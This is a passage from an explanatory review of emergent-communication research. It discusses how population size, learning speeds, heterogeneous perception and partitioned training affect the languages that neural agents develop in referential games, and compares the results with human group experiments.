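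In the best configuration, success on the held-out objects rose from 13 to 46 per cent. Much of this gain came from replacing agents. Populations without replacement usually did better than a single pair, but the difference was clear in only two of the four settings. Results were similar whether the researchers replaced the oldest agents, the worst or random ones. The newcomers apparently learned the language from the agents already there. One answerer that had trained for about 3,000 passes used nearly the same words as an older one and caused the same mistakes, for instance with green circles and red triangles.

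### Fifty pairs and a thousand candidates

In all these experiments the agents communicated about small images or a few dozen objects. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained much larger populations on much harder tasks. They used ImageNet, which has 1.4 million photographs of all kinds of things, and CelebA, which has 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. A speaker described a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener had to find the same photograph among 1,024 candidates.

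When the ImageNet test had only 16 candidates, all the pairs scored above 99.7 per cent, however they had trained. When it had 1,024, pairs that had trained with 64 candidates scored 87.4 per cent and pairs that had trained with 1,024 scored 96.1 per cent. Differences between codes can therefore fail to show up in easy tests. Training with 1,024 candidates was unstable at first, and average accuracy reached only 76.0 per cent on the training images. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty that kept the speaker's choices close to those of a slowly updated average of its earlier versions, which raised accuracy to 98.3 per cent.

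They trained populations of 1, 10 and 50 speakers, each with an equal number of listeners. At every step they drew as many random pairs as there were speakers, so each agent trained once per step on average. They also used the best of ten separately trained pairs as a stricter comparison, because the computing power needed to train a population of ten pairs could instead train ten separate ones.

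| Setting | Faces: success on new images (%) | Faces: loss with noise (%) | ImageNet: success on new images (%) | ImageNet: loss with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten | 89.0 | 37.9 | 96.1 | 18.9 |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7 | 35.8 | 97.6 | 27.8 |
| 10 pairs | 91.1 | 37.6 | 95.8 | 14.6 |
| 50 pairs | 90.7 | 38.9 | 95.3 | 15.2 |

The noise columns show how much accuracy fell when the speaker and the listener saw the photograph with different random noise added. Populations did better than an average pair on faces but slightly worse on ImageNet, and 50 pairs did no better than ten on any of the four measures. The best single pair was at least as accurate as the 50 pairs on both datasets. On faces, training with 1,024 candidates instead of 16 raised a pair's accuracy from 74.5 to 89.0 per cent, a far larger gain than it got from belonging to a population.

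The researchers also tested how useful the languages were to new listeners. They froze up to five speakers from each population and trained the listeners on their messages, either to find the photograph in a harder version of the game or to do a different task, such as recognising whose face it was. For faces, new listeners learned better from populations than from single pairs, but on the harder version of the game they learned better from ten pairs than from 50. For ImageNet, larger populations brought no benefit.

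These results are limited evidence that neural agents do not behave like people, though they are often cited for it. The human groups of eight had more structured languages than the groups of four but did not communicate significantly better, and Chaabouni and colleagues had no reliable way to measure structure for photographs. In their experiments with single pairs, topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.09 with success on new ImageNet images and 0.08 for faces. Rita and colleagues provide better evidence of a mismatch. They used objects with known attributes and found that a larger population did not by itself improve the language.

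### Imitating the best speaker and voting

Since size alone did not help, Chaabouni and colleagues tried two ways of making better use of a population. In imitation training, the speakers and listeners play as usual for a number of steps. The researchers then pick a few speakers at random. The one with the highest recent accuracy becomes the teacher, and the others learn to produce the same message as the teacher for the same photograph. These students train with the same kind of cross-entropy loss as the listener in the reconstruction game, with the teacher's symbols as the right answers. The agents then go back to playing.

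Voting requires no extra training. All the listeners read the same message, and the researchers average their probabilities for each candidate and choose the candidate with the highest average. Suppose three listeners choose between two candidates and give the correct one probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Only one listener would have chosen correctly alone, but the average is 0.57, so the group chooses correctly.

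| Setting | Faces: success on new images (%) | Faces: loss with noise (%) | ImageNet: success on new images (%) | ImageNet: loss with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, imitation | 91.8 | 35.5 | 96.8 | 13.5 |
| 50 pairs, imitation | 92.8 | 32.7 | 96.7 | 12.9 |
| 50 pairs, imitation and voting | 93.1 | 32.4 | 96.9 | 12.8 |

Imitation improved all of these results, and voting added a little more. With imitation, the larger population was clearly better on faces, though not at identifying new ImageNet photographs. The best single pair was still the most accurate on those photographs, but noise reduced its accuracy more than twice as much as it did for the populations with imitation. Chaabouni and colleagues think the pair had become too specialised. When new listeners had to recognise whose face it was, however, they learned more from populations trained without imitation.

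Imitation spreads a successful speaker's code and makes the speakers more alike, so each listener has fewer codes to learn. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Unlike the agents, the human participants were not told who was communicating best or trained to copy that person.

### What people have that the networks lacked

In 2022, Galke, Raviv and colleagues compared people with neural agents. Both learn compositional languages more easily. People also generalise better with these languages, and larger groups of people create more of them, but neural agents had not reliably shown either pattern. The only clear effect of group size among neural agents came from the autoencoders of Tieleman and colleagues, which exchanged lists of numbers rather than symbols.

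They blamed two differences in design. The agents could memorise far more than people can, and most of them only spoke or only listened. Raviv's experiment shows why memory might matter. Someone who learned a separate label for every scene from every partner would need 3 × 23 = 69 labels in a group of four and 7 × 23 = 161 in a group of eight. A systematic language like the one with "wowo-ik" needs only a few parts for shapes and directions. But a large network can store all the separate labels, so it is under less pressure to develop a systematic language.

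Galke and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the networks' capacity so that an agent cannot store a separate message for every meaning from every other agent and has to reuse parts of messages.

There are other differences between the human experiment and the largest neural one:

| | Raviv and colleagues | Chaabouni and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 4 or 8 people who both speak and listen | 1, 10 or 50 speakers and as many listeners |
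| Things to describe | 23 scenes | 1.4 million photographs, or 200,000 faces |
| Practice | 322 interactions each | hundreds of thousands of training steps |
| Shared start | eight names learned together | none |
| Main evidence | structure of the language | success on new images, noise, new listeners |

Any of these could contribute to the different results. The amount of practice seems especially important, because people in larger groups had to communicate with partners they hardly knew, while even the largest neural population trained long enough for its agents to get used to one another.

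By 2024, Galke and Raviv considered the mismatch over group size resolved. They cited two studies in which larger populations developed more structured languages, one by giving agents different learning speeds and the other by tying each speaker to a listener. "Resolved" seems too strong, because by their own account unequal learning speeds only partly restored the effect, and nobody had yet combined the two remedies. The studies also show only that networks can produce a group-size effect, not that people produce it for the same reasons.

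Galke and Raviv also acknowledged that neural agents still lacked the memory limits that they see as a cause of the effect in people. Simply shrinking the networks is not a practical solution, because neural networks tend to learn well only with many more parameters than the task requires.

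## Populations whose members learn at different speeds

People in a group differ in age, memory and other traits, but the agents in most simulated populations all share one design. In 2019, Graesser and colleagues found no link between community size and how well members converged on a language, and they suspected that the outcome depends heavily on the agents' abilities and learning settings. In 2022, Rita and colleagues tested one such setting, the speed at which each agent learns. When speeds varied, larger populations developed more structured languages, as larger groups of people do, but a small group with well-chosen speeds did even better.

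### What makes a population uniform

The agents played the reconstruction game with 256 objects, one for each combination of four attributes with four values each. The researchers held out a fifth of the objects for testing. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. At each step, a randomly drawn speaker and listener played a batch of games and then updated their networks. The researchers ran every experiment with six random seeds.

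This is the standard way to train a population, and Rita and colleagues point out that it rests on four assumptions:

1. Every speaker is equally likely to be drawn, and so is every listener.
2. Any speaker may meet any listener, and all pairings are equally likely.
3. No agent knows which partner it has.
4. All speakers have the same design and training, and so do all listeners.

The agents then differ only in their starting parameters and in random sampling. Rita and colleagues kept the first three assumptions and relaxed the fourth.

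They first confirmed that making uniform populations larger does not improve their languages. They measured language similarity, topographic similarity, generalisation and consistency (negative entropy), which is high when a speaker always uses the same message for the same object. All four had negative rank correlations with population size, from −0.14 to −0.52. Only the declines in language similarity and consistency were statistically significant, so larger uniform populations agreed less and varied their messages more, but their languages were about as compositional. Results varied as much between random seeds in large populations as in small ones.

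### Fast speakers and slow listeners

The researchers varied learning speed by giving each agent a probability p of updating its network after a game. An agent with p = 0.1 plays as often as the others but learns from only one game in ten. They preferred this to changing the learning rate, the size of each update, because very large updates can destroy what a network has learned.

They began with two speakers and two listeners, the smallest group in which speakers can be compared. Both speakers had speed p_S and both listeners had speed p_L, with values from 0.01 to 1. Changing both speeds together had no significant effect on most measures. What mattered was the ratio

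ρ = p_S / p_L.

Languages tended to be better on every measure when the ratio was higher. The ratio's rank correlation was 0.96 with language similarity, 0.97 with consistency, 0.63 with topographic similarity and 0.34 with generalisation.

The two extremes help explain why. If ρ is far below 1, the listeners learn the speakers' current code almost completely before the speakers change it. A speaker then gets full reward as soon as each object has its own message. As in the nine-object game, almost all codes that give each object its own message are disorderly.

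If ρ is far above 1, the listeners hardly change while the speakers learn, so each speaker can search for the message that works best with them. Suppose the listeners give the red square a probability of 0.6 when they read "baba" and 0.3 when they read "kiki". A fast speaker will settle on "baba", which makes it consistent. The other speaker faces the same listeners and will probably settle on "baba" too. Rita and colleagues suggest that speakers that are fast enough need only a common listener to develop a common language. A fast listener, by contrast, has time to learn a separate code for each speaker.

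This account explains consistency and agreement better than compositionality. To explain compositionality, the researchers hypothesize that fast speakers end up with codes that slow listeners find easy to learn, and that such codes tend to be compositional. They did not test this directly, but the earlier experiment, in which new listeners learned more orderly codes faster, makes it plausible.

### Other settings that change the ratio

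Learning speed may also explain the effects of other design choices. Rita and colleagues varied the size of the networks' hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units. Enlarging speakers and listeners together did not significantly change agreement, compositionality or generalisation, but making speakers larger than listeners improved the language much as faster speakers did, though less strongly.

They then checked how network size affects learning speed by training new speakers with a fixed listener. Speakers with 512, 128 and 32 units needed about 100, 250 and 900 batches to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the training objects. New listeners trained with a fixed speaker needed 50, 100 and 250. Larger networks learned faster, so the effect of capacity may come at least partly from learning speed. This matters for the proposal by Galke and colleagues to limit agents' memory. Using smaller networks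 for both speakers and listeners made little difference within the range tested, although even 64 units may be plenty for 256 objects.

The numbers of speakers and listeners matter for the same reason. If a population has two speakers and ten listeners, and each step draws one of each, then over 1,000 steps a speaker gets about 500 updates and a listener about 100, as if ρ were 5. When Rita and colleagues varied the two numbers between 1 and 100, the language changed greatly, and at the extremes it changed as expected from the speed ratio. Adding only listeners to a population therefore also makes the speakers learn faster relative to the listeners.

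### Drawing speeds at random

In the third experiment, every speaker and listener got its own speed at the start of training, drawn from a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the speed follows a bell curve, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The median speed is e^−1, or about 0.37, and roughly two thirds of the draws fall between 0.14 and 1. About a sixth are above 1. Since the speed is the probability that an agent updates after a game, these agents must update after every game.

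Size now helped. From populations of two speakers and two listeners to populations of 20 and 20, language similarity and consistency rose from low to almost the best possible values, and topographic similarity rose by 22 per cent on average. Generalisation did not change. The rank correlations from all three experiments show how much each factor mattered:

| Measure | Size, uniform speeds | Ratio ρ, two speakers and two listeners | Size, mixed speeds |
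|---|---|---|---|
| Language similarity | −0.44 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Consistency | −0.52 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Topographic similarity | −0.15 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Generalisation | −0.14 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

Population size has a real but small effect on compositionality. Squaring the correlation of 0.21 gives about 0.04, so size accounts for around 4 per cent of the variation in ranks, compared with about 40 per cent for the speed ratio in the smallest groups.

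Results also varied less across seeds in larger populations. From the smallest populations to the largest, the standard deviation fell by a factor of ten for language similarity, 15 for consistency and two for topographic similarity. Six seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the first two differences are unlikely to be noise. The human groups of eight were also more like one another than the groups of four were.

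The benefit depends on how much the speeds vary. When the researchers halved the standard deviation of the bell curve to 0.5, language similarity and consistency improved more slowly as populations grew, and compositionality barely improved. Another distribution with a similar spread gave similar results, as did a game with two attributes of ten values each.

### Whether size itself does anything

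Rita and colleagues report that the languages of mixed populations became more orderly as the populations grew, but even the largest did not match the best group of two speakers and two listeners, the one with the most favourable speed ratio. An experimenter who wants an orderly language can therefore get one with less computation by tuning the speakers' and listeners' learning speeds in a small group.

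The researchers' own explanation for the benefit of size is largely about sampling. They think that agents with extreme speeds, especially slow listeners, act as bottlenecks that force speakers to structure their language, and a larger population is more likely to contain some. The log-normal distribution lets us work out how much more likely. Call a listener slow if it updates after fewer than 14 per cent of its games. About 16 per cent of listeners are slow by this definition, so the chance of having at least one is

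1 − 0.84^N,

which is about 29 per cent for two listeners, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty.

They explain the steadier results by the law of large numbers. In a small group, the speakers may happen to be much faster or slower than the listeners. In a large group, the two sides' average speeds are nearly equal every time. But this averaging cannot explain why the languages improve, because it pushes the ratio of average speeds towards 1, the ratio in the uniform populations that did not improve with size. If the gain comes from speed differences, it must come from particular fast or slow agents rather than from the average.

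It is less clear how a few such agents could shape a whole population's language. One slow listener among twenty takes part in a twentieth of each speaker's games, while one in a group of two takes part in half. Larger groups are more likely to include a slow listener, but each slow listener has less influence in them. A cleaner test would give groups of every size the same proportions of fast and slow agents, so that adding members would not change the odds of including a slow one. If size still helped, the greater chance of including a slow agent could not be the whole explanation.

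The same caution applies to a further experiment, which varied the spread of learning speeds. Rita and colleagues compared populations of ten speakers and ten listeners with populations of two and two. The larger populations' advantage grew with the spread, and at the widest settings their language similarity was almost 200 per cent higher. With a standard deviation of 5, the widest spread tested, nearly a quarter of agents would update after fewer than one game in a hundred, so about two thirds of the small populations would contain at least one agent that hardly learns. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how badly a population of four does with such an agent.

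Michel and colleagues argue that standard training gives agents the same objective however many there are, so they class varied learning speeds as an added pressure on the population. If they are right, the experiment shows one way around the puzzle about uniform populations but does not solve it.

### What learning speed could mean in people

Rita and colleagues say it is unclear how training speed relates to human behaviour. One possible human parallel is the difference between native speakers and adults who learn a language later. Slow listeners would then have the role that Lupyan and Dale gave to adult learners, though later studies have questioned that role.

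Fixed roles limit the comparison, and Toquebiau and colleagues count them among the design choices that keep models from capturing cultural evolution. In the favourable case, all the speakers learn fast and all the listeners learn slowly. People take turns, so when a fast learner talks with a slow one, the ratio is favourable while the fast learner speaks and unfavourable while the slow one does. It could be favourable in both directions only if people learned to speak and to understand at different rates.

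Age may also affect how fast members learn. The bachelor's thesis *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations* (Dziewoński, 2025) cites a study of 669,498 English speakers which found that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17 or 18 and then declines. It also cites a simulation by Verhoef and de Boer in which populations with fast young learners and slow old ones preserved their vowels better than populations of only fast or only slow learners.

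Dziewoński tested the idea with neural agents that both speak and listen, using a separate module for each role but one learning rate for both. In populations of 2 to 20 uniform agents, neither success nor language similarity showed a consistent trend with size, which agrees with the first result of Rita and colleagues. The main experiment kept the population at ten and replaced the oldest agent with an untrained one after every ten passes through the data. All populations started from the same trained agents and ran until four complete turnovers had taken place. Listeners chose among six candidates, so guessing succeeds 17 per cent of the time. The table gives success in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

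| Learning | Within the final population | With the previous generation | Final generation with the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate for all | 82.2 | 78.9 | 29.0 |
| Slow for all | 76.6 | 65.7 | 22.6 |
| Fast for all | 68.6 | 60.8 | 29.9 |
| Fast when young, slow when old | 82.3 | 88.3 | 60.6 |

When agents learned more slowly as they aged, the final generation and the founders understood each other about twice as often as in any other population. Dziewoński attributes this to old agents barely changing, which gives newcomers a stable language to learn, and to newcomers learning it quickly enough to take over.

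This supports the general idea that a mix of speeds can do what no single speed does, but the benefit here is different, because what improved was how long the language lasted. Dziewoński's comparison does not show that the language was more compositional or that a larger population would have gained more. The fast agents also chose their messages more randomly, so learning speed was not the only thing that changed with age. Without a population in which speeds varied independently of age, we cannot tell whether varied speeds are enough or whether the older agents have to be the slow ones.

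### Agents that see or hear differently

Agents can differ in more than learning speed. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) point out that Rita and colleagues varied a single setting in otherwise identical networks. Their own community consisted of seven image-recognition networks with different architectures or training. The vision systems stayed fixed, and training changed only small layers added for communication. The messages were lists of 16 or 64 real numbers.

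All seven networks could communicate with one another, and with 16 numbers per message they picked the right image out of 64 about 97 per cent of the time. Separately trained pairs reached 99 per cent when the two networks were identical and 95 per cent when they were different. The community needed 28 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while the identical pairs needed nine. But only one speaker and one listener trained at each step, so each network in the community got a seventh of the training, or about four passes' worth. Networks with different architectures can therefore learn a shared code without great difficulty, at least when messages are continuous. Mahaut and colleagues were not testing whether populations improve communication, and their comparison does not include a community of seven identical networks, which would be needed to see whether the mixture helped.

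Differences in perception have mostly been harmful or neutral when agents use discrete messages. In earlier work on pairs of agents, *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained vision networks to treat objects of the same colour, size or shape as especially similar. These biases affected which attributes the agents' messages conveyed.

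In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) gave the speaker a sound, such as a dog barking, and had the listener find the matching picture. In a comparison group, both agents heard sounds. With five-bit messages, the mixed pairs were right 70 per cent of the time and the sound-only pairs 87 per cent. With ten or more bits, the gap was at most two percentage points, so longer messages made up for most of the mismatch.

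They also took a speaker trained with a listener that sees and paired it with one that hears. Success with the new listener was only 9 per cent at first. After 15 more passes through the data it had risen to 75 per cent, while success with the original listener had fallen from 83 to 78 per cent. After 100 passes, success was 84 per cent with the new listener and 71 per cent with the original, so a speaker with two listeners who perceive differently may have to trade off success with one against success with the other.

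Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, varied the mismatch between two agents' vision networks. The networks were identical, larger and smaller versions of the same network, or trained by different methods. The agents described photographs in five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. They had no common reward, and the listener accepted or rejected each message according to how well it fitted the listener's own view of the picture. When an agent had to pick which of ten messages from its partner matched a picture, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time with identical networks, 88 per cent with networks of different sizes and 59 per cent with networks trained by different methods. Agents with networks of different sizes shared 39 per cent fewer messages than agents with identical networks.

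Under the strongest mismatch, one agent's messages were understood 70 per cent of the time and the other's only 48 per cent, and the language matched one agent's perception more closely than the other's. These experiments used two agents, so they do not show what would happen as a mixed population grows. They do show that "heterogeneity" is too broad a term for what helped in Rita and colleagues' experiments, where all agents received the same description of each object and a speaker could improve its code by adapting to listeners who learned slowly. When agents perceive the object differently, some distinctions that one can see may be hard for the other to use, however quickly either learns.

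## Why a large population can behave like a single pair

Population size can matter when agents learn at different speeds, but that does not explain why it matters so little when the agents are all alike. After Rita and colleagues confirmed that uniform populations do not improve as they grow, Michel and colleagues investigated why. They derived the objective that a population optimizes once training has settled, and found that it has the same form for 50 speakers as for one. When they changed which messages each listener learns from, population size began to matter.

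Their agents play the referential game. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the target, and the listener learns to raise that probability. For the analysis, the researchers made every object a candidate, so the listener has to recover the object from the message alone, as in the reconstruction game, and the formulas no longer depend on the set of candidates.

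### The best response to many speakers

Suppose there are N speakers and N listeners, and any speaker may meet any listener. Let p(x) be the probability that the game draws object x, and π_i(m | x) the probability that speaker i sends message m for it. The listener does not know which speaker sent a message. Over many rounds, the messages it receives for an object therefore follow the average of the speakers' codes, or the mixture:

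π̄(m | x) = (1/N) × [π_1(m | x) + … + π_N(m | x)].

Let ρ(x | m) be the probability that the listener gives to x after reading m. Its average reward over all its speakers is

(1/N) × (E_1[log ρ(x | m)] + … + E_N[log ρ(x | m)]) = Ē[log ρ(x | m)],

where E_i is the average over objects and speaker i's messages, and Ē is the average over objects and messages from the mixture. The right-hand side is the reward of a listener with a single speaker whose code happens to be the mixture. Bayes' rule therefore gives the best response, just as it does for a pair:

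ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π̄(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π̄(m | x′),

where the sum runs over all objects.

An example shows why no other listener does better. Suppose the message "ba" means a square in three rounds out of four and a circle in the other. A listener that gives the square a probability of 0.75 scores −0.56 on average. One that gives it 0.9 scores −0.65, because it scores so badly when the object is a circle, and one that gives it 0.5 scores −0.69.

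Nothing in the formula refers to a particular listener, so all N listeners have the same best response. If they all respond this way, the average reward of the speakers is

Ē[log ρ*(x | m)].

The objective has the same formula whether N is 1 or 50. When N is 1, the mixture is the lone speaker's code and the objective is that of an ordinary pair, while a larger N only adds more codes to the mixture. Of the two losses that make up a pair's loss, the co-adaptation loss is zero because the listeners are optimal. This leaves only the information loss of the mixture, which is the uncertainty about the object after reading a message from a randomly chosen speaker.

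A large population behaves like a single pair in the sense that one speaker could replace all N speakers without changing the listeners' best response. This speaker would roll an N-sided die before each message and use the code with that number, so the listeners would receive the same messages as often as before.

The result also holds when only some of the objects are candidates. The best listener then takes the probabilities from Bayes' rule and rescales them to the candidates it sees. If those probabilities are 0.6 for a square, 0.3 for a circle and 0.1 for a triangle, and the candidates are the square and the triangle, the listener gives the square 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With a sparser communication graph, the result still holds, but each listener responds to the mixture of only the speakers it meets.

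### Two speakers with no words in common

The objective tells speakers to avoid one thing, which is using the same message for different objects. It does not tell them to agree. Suppose a square and a circle are equally likely, and speaker 1 says "ba" for the square and "ki" for the circle. One listener hears speaker 1 and speaker 2 equally often. These are the results for four codes that speaker 2 might have, with a listener at its best:

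| Speaker 2's word for the square | Speaker 2's word for the circle | Words the listener cannot interpret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba | ki | none | 0 |
| mu | lo | none | 0 |
| mu | ba | "ba" | 0.35 |
| ki | ba | "ba" and "ki" | 0.69 |

In the second row, the speakers have no words in common. When the object is a square, the listener hears "mu" half the time, and when it is a circle, never. Bayes' rule gives the square a probability of

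(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 1

after "mu", and the same calculation works for the other three words. The listener has learned two languages and understands both perfectly, so neither speaker has any reason to change. The loss is as low as in the first row, where the speakers have the same code.

The listener has trouble only when the speakers' codes conflict, so that the same message means different things. Similarly, someone who knew English and French but could not tell which one a speaker was using would not know whether "chair" meant a seat or, as in French, flesh.

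### Room for private codes

Speakers can avoid such conflicts only if there are enough messages, and neural agents usually have far more than they need. With a vocabulary of 20 and up to ten symbols per message, the agents of Michel and colleagues had at least 20^10, or 10.24 trillion, possible messages. Each of the 10,000 objects had four attributes with ten possible values, so the agents had about a billion messages per object. Twenty speakers with entirely separate codes would use 200,000 messages, or about one in 51 million of those available.

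Even without coordinating, the speakers would be unlikely to use the same message for different things. Twenty speakers make 190 pairs, and each pair has 10,000 × 10,000 ways to use the same message for two things. If all the messages were random, the expected number of these overlaps would be 19 billion divided by the 10.24 trillion possible messages, or about 0.002. Trained networks do not pick messages at random, so their codes probably overlap more than this, but there are plenty of unused messages they could switch to.

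With a narrow enough channel, speakers would have to share one code to avoid conflicts. If there were exactly as many messages as objects, a speaker with a perfect code would use every message, so any other speaker would have to use each message for the same object. However, agents may not learn with so few messages. In the reconstruction game, Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents needed on average 5.9 times as many messages as objects, which is enough for five separate codes.

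The listener also has to remember all the codes. This is hard for people but easy for large networks, and the fixed-role listeners in Toquebiau and colleagues' work remembered them all.

### Tying each listener to one speaker

The remedy that Michel and colleagues propose is partitioned training. They define an agent as one speaker together with one listener, and train the listener only on messages from its own speaker. The speakers can still play with every listener that the communication graph allows. A round runs like this:

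1. The game draws speaker i and listener j.
2. Speaker i sends a message about the target.
3. Listener j reads the message and gives a probability to each candidate. Speaker i learns from the resulting reward.
4. Listener j learns nothing. Listener i, which belongs to the same agent as the speaker, reads the same message and learns from it.

The last step keeps the listeners learning at full speed. Without it, a listener would learn only when the game paired it with its own speaker, which happens in one round in 20 in a fully connected population of 20. Having two listeners read each message increased training time by only about 5 per cent, because the gradient passes back through just one of them.

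A listener's best response now depends on its own speaker's code alone:

ρ_i*(x | m) = p(x) π_i(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π_i(m | x′).

In a fully connected population, the reward of speaker i is therefore

(1/N) × E_i[log ρ_i*(x | m)] + (1/N) × Σ E_i[log ρ_j*(x | m)],

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 agents. The researchers call the part before the plus sign internal communication. It is the objective of an ordinary pair. The part after it is mutual intelligibility, which is high when other agents' listeners understand speaker i even though they have learned only from their own speakers. The population's size now affects the objective. With two agents the two parts have equal weight, and with 20 agents the other listeners together count 19 times as much as the speaker's own.

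Separate codes now lower the reward. Suppose agent 1 uses "ba" for the square and "ki" for the circle, while agent 2 uses "mu" and "lo". Suppose also that listener 1, which has never trained on "mu", gives the square and the circle a probability of 0.5 each when it receives that word. Speaker 2 then has a loss of 0.69 in every round with listener 1. If speaker 2 occasionally tries "ba" for the square, listener 1 already interprets it correctly, and listener 2 soon learns it from speaker 2. From then on, "ba" works with both listeners and "mu" with only one, so "ba" earns a higher reward.

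This argument depends on how a listener responds to an unfamiliar word, which the formula doesn't determine. If speaker 1 never sends "mu", Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for that word, and any response from listener 1 counts as optimal. The pressure to share a code exists because networks usually guess badly when a message is unfamiliar.

Partitioning resembles self-play, which also requires an agent to understand its own messages. But unlike the agents of Lian and colleagues, partitioned agents share no parameters between their speaking and listening halves, and the listening half learns only from its own speaker. Rita and colleagues, in their 2024 review, list the study among those with agents that both speak and listen, whereas Toquebiau and colleagues list it among those with agents that do only one. Both classifications are partly right, because a partitioned agent ends up understanding the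 code it speaks but never learns from hearing other agents.

### A ring of twenty agents

To find out whether partitioned agents share a code, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 agents in a ring. Each speaker trained with three listeners, its own and those of its two neighbours. The other 17 were new partners. The researchers ran each experiment three times on ImageNet photographs and on the attribute lists, with these results for objects held out of training:

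| Measure | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, partitioned | Attributes, standard | Attributes, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with training partners (%) | 97.09 | 99.75 | 99.88 | 99.81 |
| Success with new partners (%) | 5.41 | 96.24 | 7.81 | 40.37 |
| Language similarity, training partners | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Language similarity, new partners | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

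Under standard training, agents communicated almost perfectly with their neighbours and hardly at all with anyone else. On ImageNet, success was close to zero even between agents two places apart. Both of their speakers had trained with the listener of the neighbour between them, and that listener had evidently learned to interpret each speaker separately. With partitioning, success declined gradually with distance and was still about 95 per cent between agents on opposite sides of the ring. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline in their ring of 15 agents when they added self-play.

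The improvement on attribute lists was much smaller. Success with new partners also varied widely on these lists, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so some partitioned agents understood each other well and others barely understood each other.

Partitioning did not make the speakers talk alike, either. Even on ImageNet, new partners succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but their language similarity was only 0.37. The agents apparently developed mutually intelligible codes but varied greatly in how they described the same photograph.

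The difference between the two methods took time to appear. Under standard training on ImageNet, success rose until about the tenth pass through the data. The agents then became more specialised in their training partners, and success with others fell. Partitioned agents first learned to communicate with their neighbours, reaching almost 99 per cent success after about 20 passes. Their success with distant agents then rose quickly, and was still rising slowly after 150 passes.

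A ring with two neighbours per agent is an extreme case, so the researchers repeated the attribute experiment with more neighbours. These are the success rates with new partners:

| Neighbours on each side | Speakers that a listener may meet | Standard (%) | Partitioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 20 | 7.81 | 40.37 |
| 2 | 5 of 20 | 79.67 | 99.71 |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 98.08 | 99.89 |

Partitioning did better in every case, but only slightly with three neighbours on each side. Listeners under standard training understood speakers they had never met 98 per cent of the time, so those speakers must have been using much the same code as the ones they had met. The objective did not require a shared code, since seven speakers with private codes would have earned the same reward and there was room for that many codes. The analysis shows that agents can do without a common language, but whether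 they develop one depends on how training unfolds.

### Larger groups, more orderly codes

Partitioning also made compositionality depend on population size. Michel and colleagues trained fully connected populations of 2 to 25 agents on the attribute lists and measured topographic similarity. Under standard training, similarity was about 0.30 with 3 agents and with 20. With partitioning, it was about 0.10 higher with 20 agents than with 5.

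They then tested whether the ban on learning from other speakers was responsible. In populations of ten, they let each listener learn from all the speakers with probability α and only from its own speaker otherwise, so α = 0 is partitioned training and α = 1 is standard training. Every population communicated with more than 99 per cent success. But topographic similarity had already fallen at α = 0.1, when about 9 per cent of a listener's training messages came from other agents, and as α rose it kept falling to the level of standard training.

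The equilibrium analysis explains why a little contact might be enough to lower topographic similarity, but it predicts a sharper change than the experiment found. If α is 0.1 and only speaker 2 ever says "mu", always for a square, listener 1 will rarely hear the word. But whenever it does, the object is a square, so its best response is to guess "square" with certainty. Speakers therefore face no penalty for using private words at any α above zero. If listeners always responded optimally, topographic similarity should have shown its full drop at 0.1. The steady decline suggests that rare words are hard to learn, and that speakers still gain something from using words that listeners hear often.

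In another test, the researchers changed how often speakers met other agents' listeners. They made a speaker's own listener more likely than any other by a factor of (1 − β)/β. At β = 0.5 all ten listeners are equally likely, and at β = 0 each agent talks only to itself. The factor determines what share of a speaker's rounds are with other agents:

| β | Rounds with other agents' listeners (%) | Topographic similarity |
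|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.256 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.227 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.381 |

Speakers needed only occasional contact with other agents to get most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that agents first learn to understand themselves, and that the remaining loss then comes mostly from failures to understand one another. Their training curves fit this explanation, since the mutual intelligibility loss eventually fell at all but the smallest values of β, and fell faster when β was higher. The score was lower at β = 0.001 than at 0, but this is probably noise.

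The tests suggest that contact between agents helps when speakers adapt to unfamiliar listeners and hurts when listeners adapt to unfamiliar speakers. Partitioning gives a listener no opportunity to learn a separate code for each speaker. Varied learning speeds may have worked for a related reason, since a slow listener has less opportunity to learn these codes.

### What an equilibrium cannot explain

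The equilibrium analysis assumes that every listener is large enough to represent the best response and that training finds it. *Emergent Communication* notes that in practice a listener never fits its optimum perfectly. Population size may have its effect through this gap. A listener that hears 20 speakers, each with a private code, has 20 times as many messages to learn as a listener with one speaker. Until it has learned them all, a speaker does better using messages that the listener already understands from another speaker.

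Michel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that any differences between populations of different sizes under standard training must come from the course of training or from added pressures such as imitation. They claim that the goal is the same at every size, which doesn't guarantee the same outcome. The formulas also leave out the bonus that their speakers received for varying their messages. This bonus may encourage speakers to keep several words for the same thing.

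Another gap in the analysis of partitioned training is that no agent pursues the whole objective. The objective contains a term for how well listener j understands speaker i. Either agent could in principle improve this term, but in training only speaker i does. Listener j never learns from speaker i's messages, and speaker j gets no reward for making its own listener easier to communicate with. The researchers note that nothing guarantees convergence in such a game, though their agents did converge reliably.

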